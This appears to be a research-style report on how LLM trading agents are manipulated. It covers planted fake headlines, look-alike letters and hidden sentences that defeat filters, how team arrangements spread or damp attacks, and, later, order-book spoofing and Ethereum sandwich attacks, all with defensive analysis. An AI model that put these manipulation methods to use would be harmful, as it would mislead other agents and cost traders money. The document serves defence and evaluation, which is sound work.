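A filter that reads only the text cannot tell whether a reported event happened, because a well-written fake contains the same kinds of words as a genuine report. Wang and Saxena tested the effect of wording by editing a false report of an arrest. When they removed either the named authority or the urgent wording, its success rate on one stock fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. A filter could look for those features, but real breaking news has them too.

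The main counterevidence comes from Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*. Their models judged financial claims without outside evidence and were right 95.4% of the time on one test set and 96.3% on another. The text of some false claims therefore contains clues, such as details that don't fit together. But a fixed test set does not show how well the models would detect a new fake written to resemble real news.

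Even an accurate filter can raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 96% of genuine stories and 96% of fake ones, and ten of every 1,000 stories are fake. It catches nearly all ten but also blocks about 40 of the 990 genuine stories, so about four out of five blocked stories are genuine.

Filters that detect machine-written text have a different weakness. They rely on the fact that such text tends to be more predictable, word by word, than a journalist's, and an attacker can make it less predictable. Lu and Zhang set a filter to reject 5% of genuine articles, and it removed every planted one. After they made the generated text less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of the planted articles, and those it missed still moved 67% of forecasts from one side of 50% to the other.

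Text processing is much more useful when software reads something different from what a person sees. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in two ways that readers would not notice. They replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the trading system no longer linked the headline to the stock. They also added a sentence that a program reads but a browser does not display. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, failed on 99% of headlines with swapped letters and 67% of those with hidden sentences.

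Altered headlines on a single day lowered the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points in a 14-month simulation. On average, they cut profits by only about 3%, and the system still made money, so its owner might never have noticed.

Cleaning the input counters both tricks. The software keeps only the text that a browser would display, deletes invisible characters and rejects words that mix alphabets. It also needs a table of look-alike letters, because standard Unicode normalization, which converts different encodings of a character to one form, leaves a Cyrillic "а" distinct from a Latin "a". Cleaning takes a fraction of a second and removes almost nothing that a legitimate headline needs, but it does not stop false claims written in ordinary, visible text.

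### Larger models and teams of models

A more capable model might find a fake implausible even when software can't recognize it from its wording. Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest attacks on five stocks. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, the larger GPT-4o in 44%, and GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, in 45%.

The two larger models had similar totals but different weaknesses. GPT-4o was never misled by fake indicators or false claims of agreement, which conflicted with the real market data it had, but invented facts, which it could not check, misled it 93% of the time. Invented facts misled GPT-5 only 43% of the time, but it fell for the fake indicators in 60% of cases. It ignored the invented arrest on the two stocks it did not hold but often reversed its decision on the three it already held. The percentages are rough because there were only five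 attacks and five stocks, but neither model was safe without outside evidence.

Another option is to divide the decision among several models. The researchers compared three such arrangements to a single agent, using eight stocks. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the aggregator design, three analysts separately assess the company, the price indicators and market sentiment, and another model combines their views for the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader reads the full record. The table shows how often the planted news changed the action, compared first with a single agent's normal action and then with the same team's normal action.

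| Arrangement | Compared with a single agent | Compared with the same team |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Aggregator | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The aggregator helped because it gave the trader a cautious summary in which the planted story was only one consideration. Debate did not help, because the analysts repeated the story to each other until it looked like a shared conclusion. At least one analyst's output included the story in every run of all three arrangements, so the trader was protected by refusing to act on it.

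An aggregator needs five model calls per decision instead of one. The researchers estimate that each GPT-4o-mini call costs $0.0005, so ten decisions a day would cost 2.5 cents. The extra time may matter more than the money for an agent that trades on breaking news.

The 9% is promising, but the comparison on ordinary news doesn't show how often the aggregator would also dismiss a genuine report of an arrest. Both the aggregator and the single agent wanted to trade only one of the eight stocks on that news, and a team that ignored every dramatic claim would have scored just as well.

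*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) attacked four arrangements of trading agents through planted data and compromised team members, and according to Wang and Saxena, it concluded that none was inherently robust. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* found in tests on six technology stocks that attacks on one role can spread through the whole team.

If all the agents in a team read the same feed, their agreement does not corroborate a story. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumors more than half the time under majority voting. They did no better when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

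Checking a story against separate feeds should be a stronger defense. Wang and Saxena recommend it but did not test it. The closest test is Lu and Zhang's, in which a model made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With this method, one planted article moved 18% of forecasts across the 50% line, which is close to random variation. Five planted articles moved 52%, because they often outnumbered the genuine ones. Separate feeds would likewise help only if an attacker could not plant a story in most of them.

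### Four real hoaxes

Invented hoaxes may be more or less convincing than real ones, so in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena replayed four that had moved real markets: the Emulex release, a 2013 post about explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, a 2022 post from a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly, and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The table shows how often each of three newer models sold its position.

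| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press post | at most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | at most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly post | 0% | 25% | 97% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the two explosion reports, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation. This is better than any result in the October benchmark, and it shows that a model can be cautious without special instructions. But Luna was not cautious with every story. It always sold on the Emulex release, and it sold 77% of the time on an invented, unsourced headline about an SEC investigation. Stronger models released since these tests may do better, but an owner would need to test them to find out.

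A model can also do well on an old hoax because it remembers it, which won't protect it against a new one. When the Associated Press post contained Barack Obama's name, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. When the post said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96%.

The four cases show why an agent needs to check both a story's provenance and whether other sources corroborate it. All four stories would probably have passed a check of the source label alone, because they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. A search for a second source could have exposed the White House story, because other newsrooms would have reported an explosion there immediately. Checking with the companies themselves would have been better for the Emulex and Eli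 Lilly hoaxes, since articles that repeated the Emulex release would not have been independent confirmation.

### How to grade a checker

A checker that blocks all news has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure the false-positive rate, the share of genuine stories that the checker blocks or discounts. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defenses by attack success at the same false-positive rate on real news. Most checkers have an adjustable threshold, so a tester can plot both rates as the threshold changes. One checker is clearly better than another if it lets fewer fakes through at every false-positive rate the owner would accept.

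The invented headline game from the start of the report shows how to choose that rate. Trading on a genuine headline earns $8, and trading on a fake loses $20. Suppose 5% of headlines are fake and a checker stops 90% of them. It saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $20, or 90 cents per headline. If it also blocks a share f of genuine headlines, it gives up 0.95 × f × $8 per headline. The checker is therefore worth using only if f is below about 12%. If 1% of headlines are fake, the limit drops to about 2.3%. A checker that blocks 5% of genuine headlines would be worth using in the first case but would lose money in the second.

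The copy-removal test shows that the same checker can also make some models reject more true claims than others. Phi4 accepted 51% of true claims when it saw all the reports and 49% when it saw one from each group. Llama 3.2, a smaller model made by Meta, went from 34% to 24%. Repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, so removing the copies cut the number of true claims it accepted by almost a third.

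The genuine stories in a test should include breaking news about arrests, investigations and takeovers, since a checker that lets routine market commentary through may still block these. The fakes should look like ordinary items in the feed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when Wang and Saxena marked a planted item as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same content appeared as an unmarked headline. The three other models they compared changed theirs in 60% to 72% of unmarked trials.

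### Whether more sources improve the agent's trading

A second source can expose a lie, but that doesn't mean an agent should read more news in general. Wang ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash through three periods of US stock prices with and without headlines. Returns without headlines were 0.3 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher. When each stock came with another company's headlines, returns were 2.2 points lower, and the interval again included zero. These intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit from relevant headlines. The agents traded large US stocks and made decisions once a week, so the result may not apply to faster agents or less closely watched companies.

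Some results suggest that news reduced risk. Without headlines, the agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger. In a smaller test, giving Luna six headlines per stock instead of three reduced its largest fall from a peak by 4.5 points, though the interval ran from 0.2 to 9.9. But agents that received another company's headlines took no measurably greater risk, so it is unclear whether the content of the headlines helped.

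More articles can make a model's forecasts worse. Lu and Zhang scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Before they planted any articles, adding news raised one small model's score from 0.159 to 0.250, because the model tended to give higher probabilities when it had more articles to read. Every open news source is another place to plant a story. A filter that kept only the most relevant articles did not help, because articles written to influence a particular forecast were more relevant than most real news.

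The owner can keep the agent's regular feed short and have the agent search more widely only when a trade depends on a particular claim. The example agent, which makes ten trades a day, would then rarely need to check more than ten stories a day.

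## Ignoring unverified news, and what waiting costs

Checking a story takes time, and the price may move before the agent finishes. The agent can trade immediately, trade immediately with a smaller position, wait for confirmation, or never trade on news. Dugast and Foucault (2014) model the choice between trading immediately and checking first in *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals*. A speculator who trades before examining a signal may be trading on false news, while one who examines it first may find that the price already reflects it. The better policy therefore depends on how likely the story is to be true and how much profit remains after the check.

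### How fast the profit disappears

Wang measured how prices moved after headlines about ten large US stocks in 2026. The test was to buy a stock after good news and sell it short after bad news, with returns measured relative to an S&P 500 index fund. The last two columns show returns after trading costs of 0.1%.

| News | Whole move, to the next day's close | Move in about the first hour | Left for a trade an hour later | Left for a trade at the next market open |
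|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings and company forecasts | 0.92% | 0.40% | 0.41% | 0.31% |
| Other news | 0.36% | 0.09% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

Before costs, 57% of the move after earnings news and 75% of the move after other news came after the first hour, but these shares are very uncertain. The 0.41% move that remained an hour after earnings news has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3% to 1.1%, so Wang concludes that a trade made then earned nothing measurable. Some profit may have remained but been too small to detect in 143 events.

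Trading faster did not clearly help either. Over the last 58 trading days, an agent that traded at the first five-minute price after an earnings headline earned 0.28% on average, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Wang's sample contains only 38 earnings events with five-minute prices, too few to show whether trading faster helps. Wang and Saxena assume that the profit from news decays within seconds to minutes, which is one reason they tested small, fast models.

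Many headlines can be checked without delaying a trade. About two thirds of the earnings and forecast headlines came out when the main market was closed. An agent that trades only in regular hours has to wait for the opening anyway, and can use that time to find the company's filing.

The decline is clearer over longer periods. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) measures how closely forecasts made from headlines move with later stock returns, using news from 2004 to 2025. With the language model Llama-2, this measure fell from 1.21 to 0.29 within a few trading days and was 0.13 on the fifth day. Two thirds of that 0.13 came from each company's usual forecast return rather than the latest news.

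Many tests have made news look more profitable than it is by getting the timing wrong. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. When the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade, but this matching let it trade at the 4 p.m. close on headlines that came out that evening. When each trade waited for the next opening price after the headline, the rule lost 6.7 basis points. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) avoids this error in its test of GPT-3.5 by buying at the next opening price after an overnight headline and at the closing price after most daytime ones.

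News about the whole economy may take longer to reach prices. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) used ChatGPT-3.5 to sort front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* between 1996 and 2022 into good and bad news. The balance between them helped predict the stock market's return, which suggests that prices reacted late. However, the model's training data may have covered most of those years, so memorized information could have contributed to the result.

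### When waiting pays

Let p be the chance that an item is true, g the gain if it is true and the agent trades at once, and L the loss if it is false. Let r be the share of the gain that remains after the check. If the check catches every fake and passes every true story, the expected profits are:

acting at once = p × g − (1 − p) × L

waiting = p × r × g

Waiting is better when the second is larger, which means:

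r > 1 − (1 − p) × L ÷ (p × g)

Suppose g is 1.5% and L is 3%, so a $5,000 trade gains $75 on a true story and loses $150 on a fake. The next table shows how much of the gain must remain for waiting to be the better choice. Its last column assumes a weaker checker that catches 90% of fakes and blocks 5% of true stories.

| Chance that the item is true | Expected profit from acting at once | Gain that must remain, perfect check | Gain that must remain, weaker check |
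|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $72.75 | 98% | Waiting never pays |
| 95% | $63.75 | 89% | 95% |
| 80% | $30.00 | 50% | 58% |
| 60% | −$15.00 | Any amount | 14% |

Acting at once breaks even when the chance that the story is true is L ÷ (g + L), or about 67%. At 60% it loses money, so the last column compares waiting with not trading. The table leaves out trading costs. The example agent pays 8 basis points per trade, so if the gain left after the check is smaller than that, it should not trade even on a confirmed story.

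Wang estimates that 57% of the gain from earnings news remains after an hour. At that rate, waiting an hour for a perfect check is worthwhile if the item has less than about an 82% chance of being true. If 75% remains, the limit rises to 89%. Both limits are probably somewhat low, because Wang measured the whole move from the last price before the headline. Even a fast agent could not have traded at that price, so a real agent would lose less by waiting.

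Using a single policy for all news is therefore wasteful. The agent can act at once on a filing that its software downloads directly from the regulator, because p is close to 1. It should check an anonymous post before trading on it, unless the check would take so long that no profit would be left.

The agent can also estimate r in real time. *Uncertainty about What's in the Price* (Peress and Schmidt, 2023) models traders who use recent price movements to judge whether the market already knows their news. If the agent expects a 1.5% rise and the price has already risen 0.9%, then 40% of the gain remains. The agent can't tell from this estimate whether the story is true.

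Some traders can wait without losing much profit. In the model in *News Trading and Speed* (Foucault, Hombert and Roşu, 2016), a fast trader still makes a large share of its profit from long-term price changes, but that trader has private information about what the asset is worth. An agent that only reads public headlines has less other information to trade on once the price has moved.

Waiting to sell a stock the agent already owns after bad news may cost nothing. In Wang's tests on large US stocks, holdings with recent bad news beat the index fund by 1.09% over the next 20 trading days, and those the agents sold did no worse than those they kept. This result isn't a reliable guide for smaller companies, since a real fraud can make a small stock nearly worthless.

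### Why fakes become more common when agents believe them

The rule treats p as fixed, but, as in the earlier headline game, an agent that falls for fakes attracts more of them. Suppose an agent sees 95 true items and five fakes, and trades $5,000 on each. At the gains and losses above, it earns $6,375. With 24 fakes among the same 95 true items, p falls to about 80% and its profit to $3,525. With 48 fakes, the agent loses $75.

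Very little prevents the number of fake news items from rising. Wang and Saxena estimate that writing one with a language model costs less than one cent, and that someone trading ahead of the resulting orders could make about $10 from each agent. The $10 figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes a thinly traded stock. At that rate, an attacker could make $10,000 per story from 1,000 agents that read the same feed. The attacker would also need capital, a brokerage account and a willingness to break the law.

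One small agent hardly affects this incentive, which depends on how many agents react in the same way. An owner can therefore face more fakes because other people's agents trade on unverified news. When many traders act at once, they also push the price to its new level sooner, which leaves less for anyone who waits. So having many fast agents in the market lowers both p and r.

In Dugast and Foucault's model, when news is more reliable, more speculators trade on it before checking it. A rise in false news should therefore make more of them wait, making fake news less profitable. The model also predicts that cheaper technology for fast trading makes prices reflect information better on average, but causes more crashes that quickly reverse.

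An owner should therefore keep updating p rather than set it once from last year's headlines. The software can record which items from each source later proved false, and lower p when a source gets worse. It should also use a lower p for the kinds of stories attackers prefer, such as a sudden arrest, than for routine company announcements.

### Sizing a trade by trust in the source

Under the rule above, halving the position halves both the gain and the loss, so the best choice is the full position if acting at once has a positive expected profit, and no position if it has a negative one. An agent might still trade a smaller position because p may be wrong, and because an attacker earns less from an agent that trades less.

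Limiting each trade in simple proportion to a trust score, as Wang and Saxena propose, has a flaw. With a score of 0.6, the agent would trade $3,000 on an item that has only a 60% chance of being true, and would lose $9 on average. A better formula starts from the break-even chance, here called b:

position = full position × (p − b) ÷ (1 − b)

The agent takes a position only when p is above b. With b at 67%, it would trade $4,250 at p = 95%, $2,000 at p = 80% and nothing at p = 60%. At p = 80%, trading $2,000 instead of the full $5,000 cuts the loss from a fake story from $150 to $60, but also cuts the expected profit from $30 to $12. The agent can trade the remaining $3,000 later if it confirms the story. If 57% of the gain remains by then, the combined expected profit is about $32, slightly more than from trading the full $5,000 at once.

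Software outside the model has to apply the formula, because language models tend not to reduce their orders under uncertainty. In Wang and Saxena's main test, 95% of the 2,730 successful attacks changed the action itself, for example from holding to selling, and 5% changed just the number of shares.

The scores also have to match how often stories turn out to be true. If items with a score of 0.8 are true only 60% of the time, the agent makes $2,000 trades that lose $6 on average. An attacker can also plant many stories at once. If the agent believed ten fakes about ten companies, it would put $20,000 into trades on unconfirmed news and lose $600. So the owner needs to limit the total amount in trades based on unconfirmed stories, as well as the size of each trade.

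If the agent reacts to an unconfirmed bad story only by postponing a planned purchase, and the story is false, it loses about $3.50, the expected profit of an average trade. Selling an existing position or betting against the stock can cost much more, so these actions should require stronger evidence.

### Cautious settings and fixed routines

An owner might tell the agent to be careful instead of checking each news item. Wang and Saxena tested this by changing the trading-mode setting in the agent's prompt. They showed the agent ten fake stories on each of five stocks, three times per mode. The table shows how often the stories changed the agent's decision, broken down by what it would have done without them.

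| Mode | Would have held (3 stocks) | Would have bought (2 stocks) | All 5 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Medium | 45% | 70% | 55% |
| Conservative | 0% | 70% | 28% |

Conservative mode stopped every attack on stocks the agent had no plan to trade, but was no better than medium mode on the two stocks the agent was about to buy. This is probably because the setting raised the evidence needed to open a new trade but didn't protect a decision the agent had already made. On Tesla, one of those two stocks, the conservative agent was easier to influence than the aggressive one (70% versus 50%).

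These percentages don't directly measure losses, since they count a canceled purchase the same as a forced sale. The test also did not measure how many genuine stories conservative mode would ignore.

Giving the agent a fixed routine is another way to limit its reactions. Yan and colleagues also tested false news on their adaptive type of agent, which chose its own steps, and their procedural type, which followed a fixed sequence. The test again covered one month and left out trading fees.

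| Agent and news | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Average share of capital invested | Largest share in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 75% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 84% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 69% | 77% |
| Procedural, fake news | 5.83% | 0.99% | 27% | 19% |

Genuine news raised the adaptive agent's return but also led it to put up to 80% of its money into one stock. With fake news, the agent made similarly concentrated bets and earned less than with no added news. The procedural agent had much smaller losses along the way, partly because it kept most of its money in cash.

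The experiment does not show that a fixed routine resists false news. Yan and colleagues call the procedural agent's 5.83% result close to its clean baseline, but they did not include a procedural run without fake news in that comparison. In their separate test of altered holdings, a procedural agent whose holdings were left unaltered gained only 0.9%. They also note that the procedural agent given fake news still followed the false stories in its decisions, while its structure limited the size of its bets.

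Chance may also explain much of the difference in returns. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Those runs covered most of a year, and chance would tend to produce a smaller gap over Yan and colleagues' one month. But their adaptive agent took far more concentrated positions, which would tend to widen the gap. The change in concentration is therefore more informative than the change in profit, and it supports a cap on each holding.

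### Order books that others can fake

People can fake supply and demand as well as news. In spoofing, traders mislead others by placing large orders that they intend to cancel before they fill. A spoofer who wants to sell might first place large buy orders slightly below the best bid. An agent that mistakes these orders for real demand raises its bid. The spoofer then sells to it and cancels the buy orders.

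Spoofing, or placing fake orders, doesn't directly affect agents that never use the order book to predict prices. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 1,000 traders who did not read the book and ten who used it to predict short-term price moves. Spoofing harmed the ten, and larger fake orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

A less drastic defense is to ignore only the part of the order book where fake orders are likely. In simulations with 64 ordinary traders and one spoofer, some traders priced their orders from their own estimate of the asset's value alone. Others learned from past orders which prices other traders were likely to accept, which usually earned them more but exposed them to spoofing. The spoofer did best by placing its fake orders just behind the best bid.

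The learning traders therefore left the second price level out of their calculations. This cost them little profit when nobody was spoofing, while ignoring the best bid and ask cost them much more. In one type of market, with small price shocks and poor private information, spoofing cost traders who read the whole order book 0.7% to 1% of their combined gains. When they all ignored the second level, spoofing did not change their gains.

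The defense depends on choosing the right level. In those simulations, the spoofer could move its orders further back, but this reduced their effect on the price. *Learning Not to Spoof* found no such difference among fake orders placed three to eight levels deep. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) also cites earlier work that found spoof orders deep in the book. Ignoring one level may therefore not protect an agent that adds up all visible demand.

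An exchange can also hide price levels from everyone, rather than leaving individual traders to ignore them. In the same 64-trader simulations, hiding the best price levels made spoofing rarer, and in some markets stopped it completely. But where the asset's value changed sharply, traders lost more from the missing information than they gained from the protection.

How much this matters depends on the market. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to other traders, when there were many orders to trade against. For large US stocks, the example agent could lose little by ignoring displayed orders when it forecasts prices and using the order book only to estimate what its own trade will cost. In a thinly traded token, it should give more weight to completed trades, which usually cost more to fake than cancellable orders.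 Completed trades are not fully reliable either, because a manipulator can trade with itself.

### Trading without news

An agent that never trades on news gives up the profit it could have made from it. Suppose three of the example agent's ten daily trades depend on news and are as profitable as the others. Dropping them costs $10.50 a day, about half of its $20 profit. If the agent kept those trades and lost $150 to a fake story every 14 trading days, the losses would cancel what the trades earned. If it fell for fakes less often, trading on news would still be worthwhile, and checking stories first might be better than either ignoring them all or trading on them unchecked.

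Wang's agents earned about as much without headlines, so the actual loss from ignoring news may be smaller. Wang also ran simple trading rules on the same 56 large US stocks, with trading costs included. Only one of the rules in the table uses news.

| Strategy | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend following | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Buying after sharp short-term falls | +4.9% | −8.6% | +6.3% |
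| Buying at new 20-day highs | −6.5% | −15.1% | +27.6% |
| Buying after positive headlines | +2.0% | −16.3% | +23.4% |
| Holding all 56 stocks equally | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Trend following, which buys stocks whose recent average price has risen above a longer-term average, beat the headline rule in all three periods. It also earned more than every language-model agent in 2026 and 2020. The 2020 returns are overstated because the list consists of companies that are large today, and someone trading in 2020 could not have known which companies those would be. Strategies that ignore news can also lose money, as buying at new highs did.

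An agent can also hold an index fund or restore fixed portfolio weights at set intervals without using news. It can place limit orders to try to earn the spread, but this is riskier because faster traders may fill its old orders when real news changes the price. It can reduce that risk by canceling its orders before scheduled earnings announcements. It still needs notices of trading halts, stock splits and delistings, which it can get directly from the exchange or broker.

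An agent that ignores headlines can still lose money to a hoax. If other traders sell on a false story, an agent that reacts to one-minute price drops will sell too. A slower strategy is much less exposed. If a stock closes 10% lower for a single day, its 200-day average falls by only about 0.05%, so a hoax that the market corrects within hours would rarely change a decision based on that average.

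## Sending blockchain trades through private relays

On Ethereum, anyone can read an ordinary order before it goes through. A private relay hides an agent's order from the public by sending it directly to the companies that build blocks. Those companies can still read the order, so the relay protects the agent only if they don't trade on it or share it.

### From wallet to block

On Ethereum, the agent's wallet software writes the trade as a transaction that specifies the pool, the amount to pay and the smallest amount the agent will accept in return. The software signs the transaction with the owner's key and sends it to a server, often one run by a wallet company. The server normally broadcasts the transaction to the public mempool.

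Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Specialized companies called builders collect transactions, choose their order and bid to have their block used. Validators, the computers that maintain the chain, take turns choosing a block and usually take the highest bid. A trade goes through only after a validator chooses a block that contains it. Until then, searchers, who run bots that look for profitable pending transactions, can pay a builder to place their own trades directly before and after it. The industry calls the profit from ordering transactions maximal extractable value, or MEV.

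Sending a trade through a private relay avoids broadcasting it publicly, but the trade is still visible to the trading application, the relay and the builders before it is final.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the different paths that transactions take on other blockchains. Solana and Monad have no public mempool and forward each transaction to the validators that will produce the next blocks. Arbitrum and Base are layer-2 chains, which process trades separately and record the results on Ethereum. On each, a single operator called the sequencer receives and orders all transactions. Tron has a public mempool, but its block producers are supposed to process transactions in order of arrival, so that nobody can pay to go first.

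### The arithmetic of a sandwich attack

Suppose a pool with the same pricing rule as in the earlier example holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 USDC, so the quoted price is $2,000 per ETH. An agent that spends $20,000 on ETH receives 9.901 ETH if nobody interferes. With a slippage tolerance of 1%, it will accept as little as 9.802 ETH.

An attacker who sees this order buys 5.037 ETH before it executes, paying $10,126 and raising the price. The agent's purchase then goes through at the worst price the agent allows and raises the price further. The attacker sells the 5.037 ETH for $10,328, a profit of $202 before fees. The agent receives 0.099 ETH less than it would have without the attack, a loss of about $200.

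The tolerance limits the agent's loss because a much larger first purchase by the attacker would make the agent's trade fail, leaving the attacker with overpriced ETH. The next table repeats the calculation for other tolerances. It assumes that the pool charges 0.3% per trade and that the price changes randomly between the quote and the block, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, as it might for a small token.

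| Slippage tolerance | Attacker's first purchase | Agent's loss | Attacker's profit after pool fees | Chance that an honest price move makes the trade fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,006 | $20 | $14 | 31% |
| 0.5% | $5,044 | $100 | $70 | 0.6% |
| 1% | $10,126 | $200 | $141 | Below 0.1% |
| 3% | $30,845 | $600 | $419 | Below 0.1% |

At a tolerance of 0.1%, the attacker's $14 might not cover the network fees for two transactions, but almost a third of the agent's trades would fail. Waiting three blocks instead of one also raises the failure rate, from 0.6% to about 7% at a tolerance of 0.5%. A failed trade costs the agent the profit it would have made and, on the public route, usually a network fee. The price of ETH itself typically moves much less than 0.2% in 12 seconds, so a tight tolerance costs the agent less when it trades ETH.

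Small trades in large pools are poor targets at any tolerance. The attacker pays the pool's fee twice, and in a pool of this type the attack is profitable only if the victim's market impact exceeds the fee. The $20,000 purchase has an impact of 1%, above the 0.3% fee. A $5,000 purchase would have an impact of only 0.25%, so an attacker who targeted it alone would lose money. The example agent, which pays only 8 basis points per trade in ordinary costs, would mostly use pools large enough to make its trades safe. But if it used a pool with $1,000,000 on each side, a 1% tolerance would put $50 of each $5,000 trade at risk, and one successful attack would cancel the expected profit of 14 trades.

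### Plain relays and relays with an auction

A plain private relay forwards the trade only to one or more builders. The user has to trust the relay's operator and every builder that receives the trade. Flashbots' *Quick Start*, the guide to one of the main Ethereum relays, warns that users are trusting builders not to trade ahead of them or disclose the transaction to searchers.

Other relays auction the right to trade just after the user, which is valuable because a large trade moves the pool's price away from the price on other markets. After the $20,000 purchase above, the pool's price is about $2,040, while other exchanges still quote $2,000. A searcher who buys 9.9 ETH elsewhere and sells it to the pool can earn up to $198 before fees. This trade, called a back-run, doesn't harm the user, whose own trade has already gone through. The relay gives most of the winning searcher's bid to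 the user. If the winning bid is $100 and the user's share is 90%, the user gets back $90, almost half of what the trade lost to market impact.

To make a bid, searchers need to know something about the trade, and the same information can help an attacker. The main Ethereum relays deal with this problem differently:

| Route | What searchers see before the trade goes through | What the user can get back |
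|---|---|---|
| Public mempool | Everything | Nothing |
| Plain private relay | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flashbots, default setting | An identifier, the pool and the fact that someone is trading | 90% of the auction refund |
| MEV Blocker, shared setting | Most details of the trade, mixed in with decoy trades | 90% of the winning bid |
| Blink | Everything, but only for approved searchers | A payment that the relay sets |

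MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction* explains that a searcher who acts on a decoy risks trading around an order that will never go through. The relay also hides the slippage tolerance from searchers, so an attacker can't calculate the best size for a first purchase. It doesn't show searchers a trade at all if a back-run is unlikely. Users who don't want an auction can choose the full-privacy setting, which pays no rebates.

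The company a user trusts can also change. In January 2026, SMG (2026) announced that it had acquired MEV Blocker. SMG is a division of Consensys, which makes the MetaMask wallet.

### Fees, delays and missed blocks

These relays generally don't charge users per trade, and Flashbots' users pay no network fee for failed trades. The main drawback is delay. According to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*, about 10% of Ethereum blocks contain no private transactions. This adds only about a second to the average wait, but an agent that needs the next block will miss it about one time in ten.

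The number of builders that receive the trade makes a larger difference. By default, Flashbots sends a trade only to its own builder. If a builder produces a quarter of all blocks, a trade sent only to that builder will take four blocks on average, or 48 seconds. In the faster setting, Flashbots sends the trade to all registered builders, so the user must trust more companies. Validators also keep a larger part of any refund. If the trade hasn't gone through after 25 blocks, about five minutes, Flashbots drops it.

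A user can instead ask for a public fallback, where Flashbots sends the trade to the public mempool after 25 blocks, or sooner if the next validator doesn't accept private blocks. This makes the trade more likely to go through but also exposes it to attackers. A trade can also become public by accident. Flashbots warns that MetaMask may resend a trade publicly if the user switches relays before it is confirmed. An agent's software should therefore not resend a slow trade through an ordinary server.

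*Private MEV Protection RPCs* (Vinyas and Janicot, 2025) compared four relays by submitting 273 transactions through each in December 2024 and January 2025. Successful transactions took an average of 1.34 blocks with MEV Blocker, 1.49 with Flashbots, 1.56 with Blink and 1.86 with Merkle, which has since merged with Blink. The paper attributes the slower results of Blink and Merkle partly to their fees. Both take 90% of the priority fee, the tip that the user adds for fast service, so builders earn less by including these trades.

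The paper's closing summary gives success rates of 84% to 85% for three relays and 70% for Merkle, but an earlier passage gives rates above 90% for the same three and 74% for Merkle. If 15% of the example agent's trades failed and it could not retry them, it would lose about $5 a day. The extra cost of using a relay is probably less than that, because public trades fail too, but the benchmark did not include the public route.

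Prices on MEV Blocker were 21 basis points better than on Flashbots and 9 better than on the other two. These gaps are larger than the example agent's profit margin, but the evidence for them is weak. Each comparison used fewer than 100 swaps, and only the gap with Flashbots was significant even at the loose 10% level. The four copies of each trade may also have affected each other's prices, with the fastest copy getting the best price. Both researchers worked for CoW DAO, which helped run MEV Blocker at the time.

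In the benchmark, trades between ETH and USDC, which have large pools, produced no back-runs, so there were no profits to rebate. For less heavily traded tokens, MEV Blocker and Flashbots paid rebates, while the researchers received none from Blink or Merkle. An agent that trades only in large pools therefore gains almost nothing from the auction and can choose full privacy.

### How often attackers reach private trades

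Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, measured sandwich attacks on both routes in November and December 2024. They treated an Ethereum transaction as public if an archive of the mempool had recorded it before it entered a block, and as private otherwise. They then looked for cases in which one address bought before a victim and sold after it within the same block. Their counts allow a comparison of the two routes:

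| Route | Sandwiched swaps | Other swaps | Share sandwiched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 123,030 | 3,516,164 | 3.4% |
| Private | 3,126 | 8,753,267 | 0.04% |

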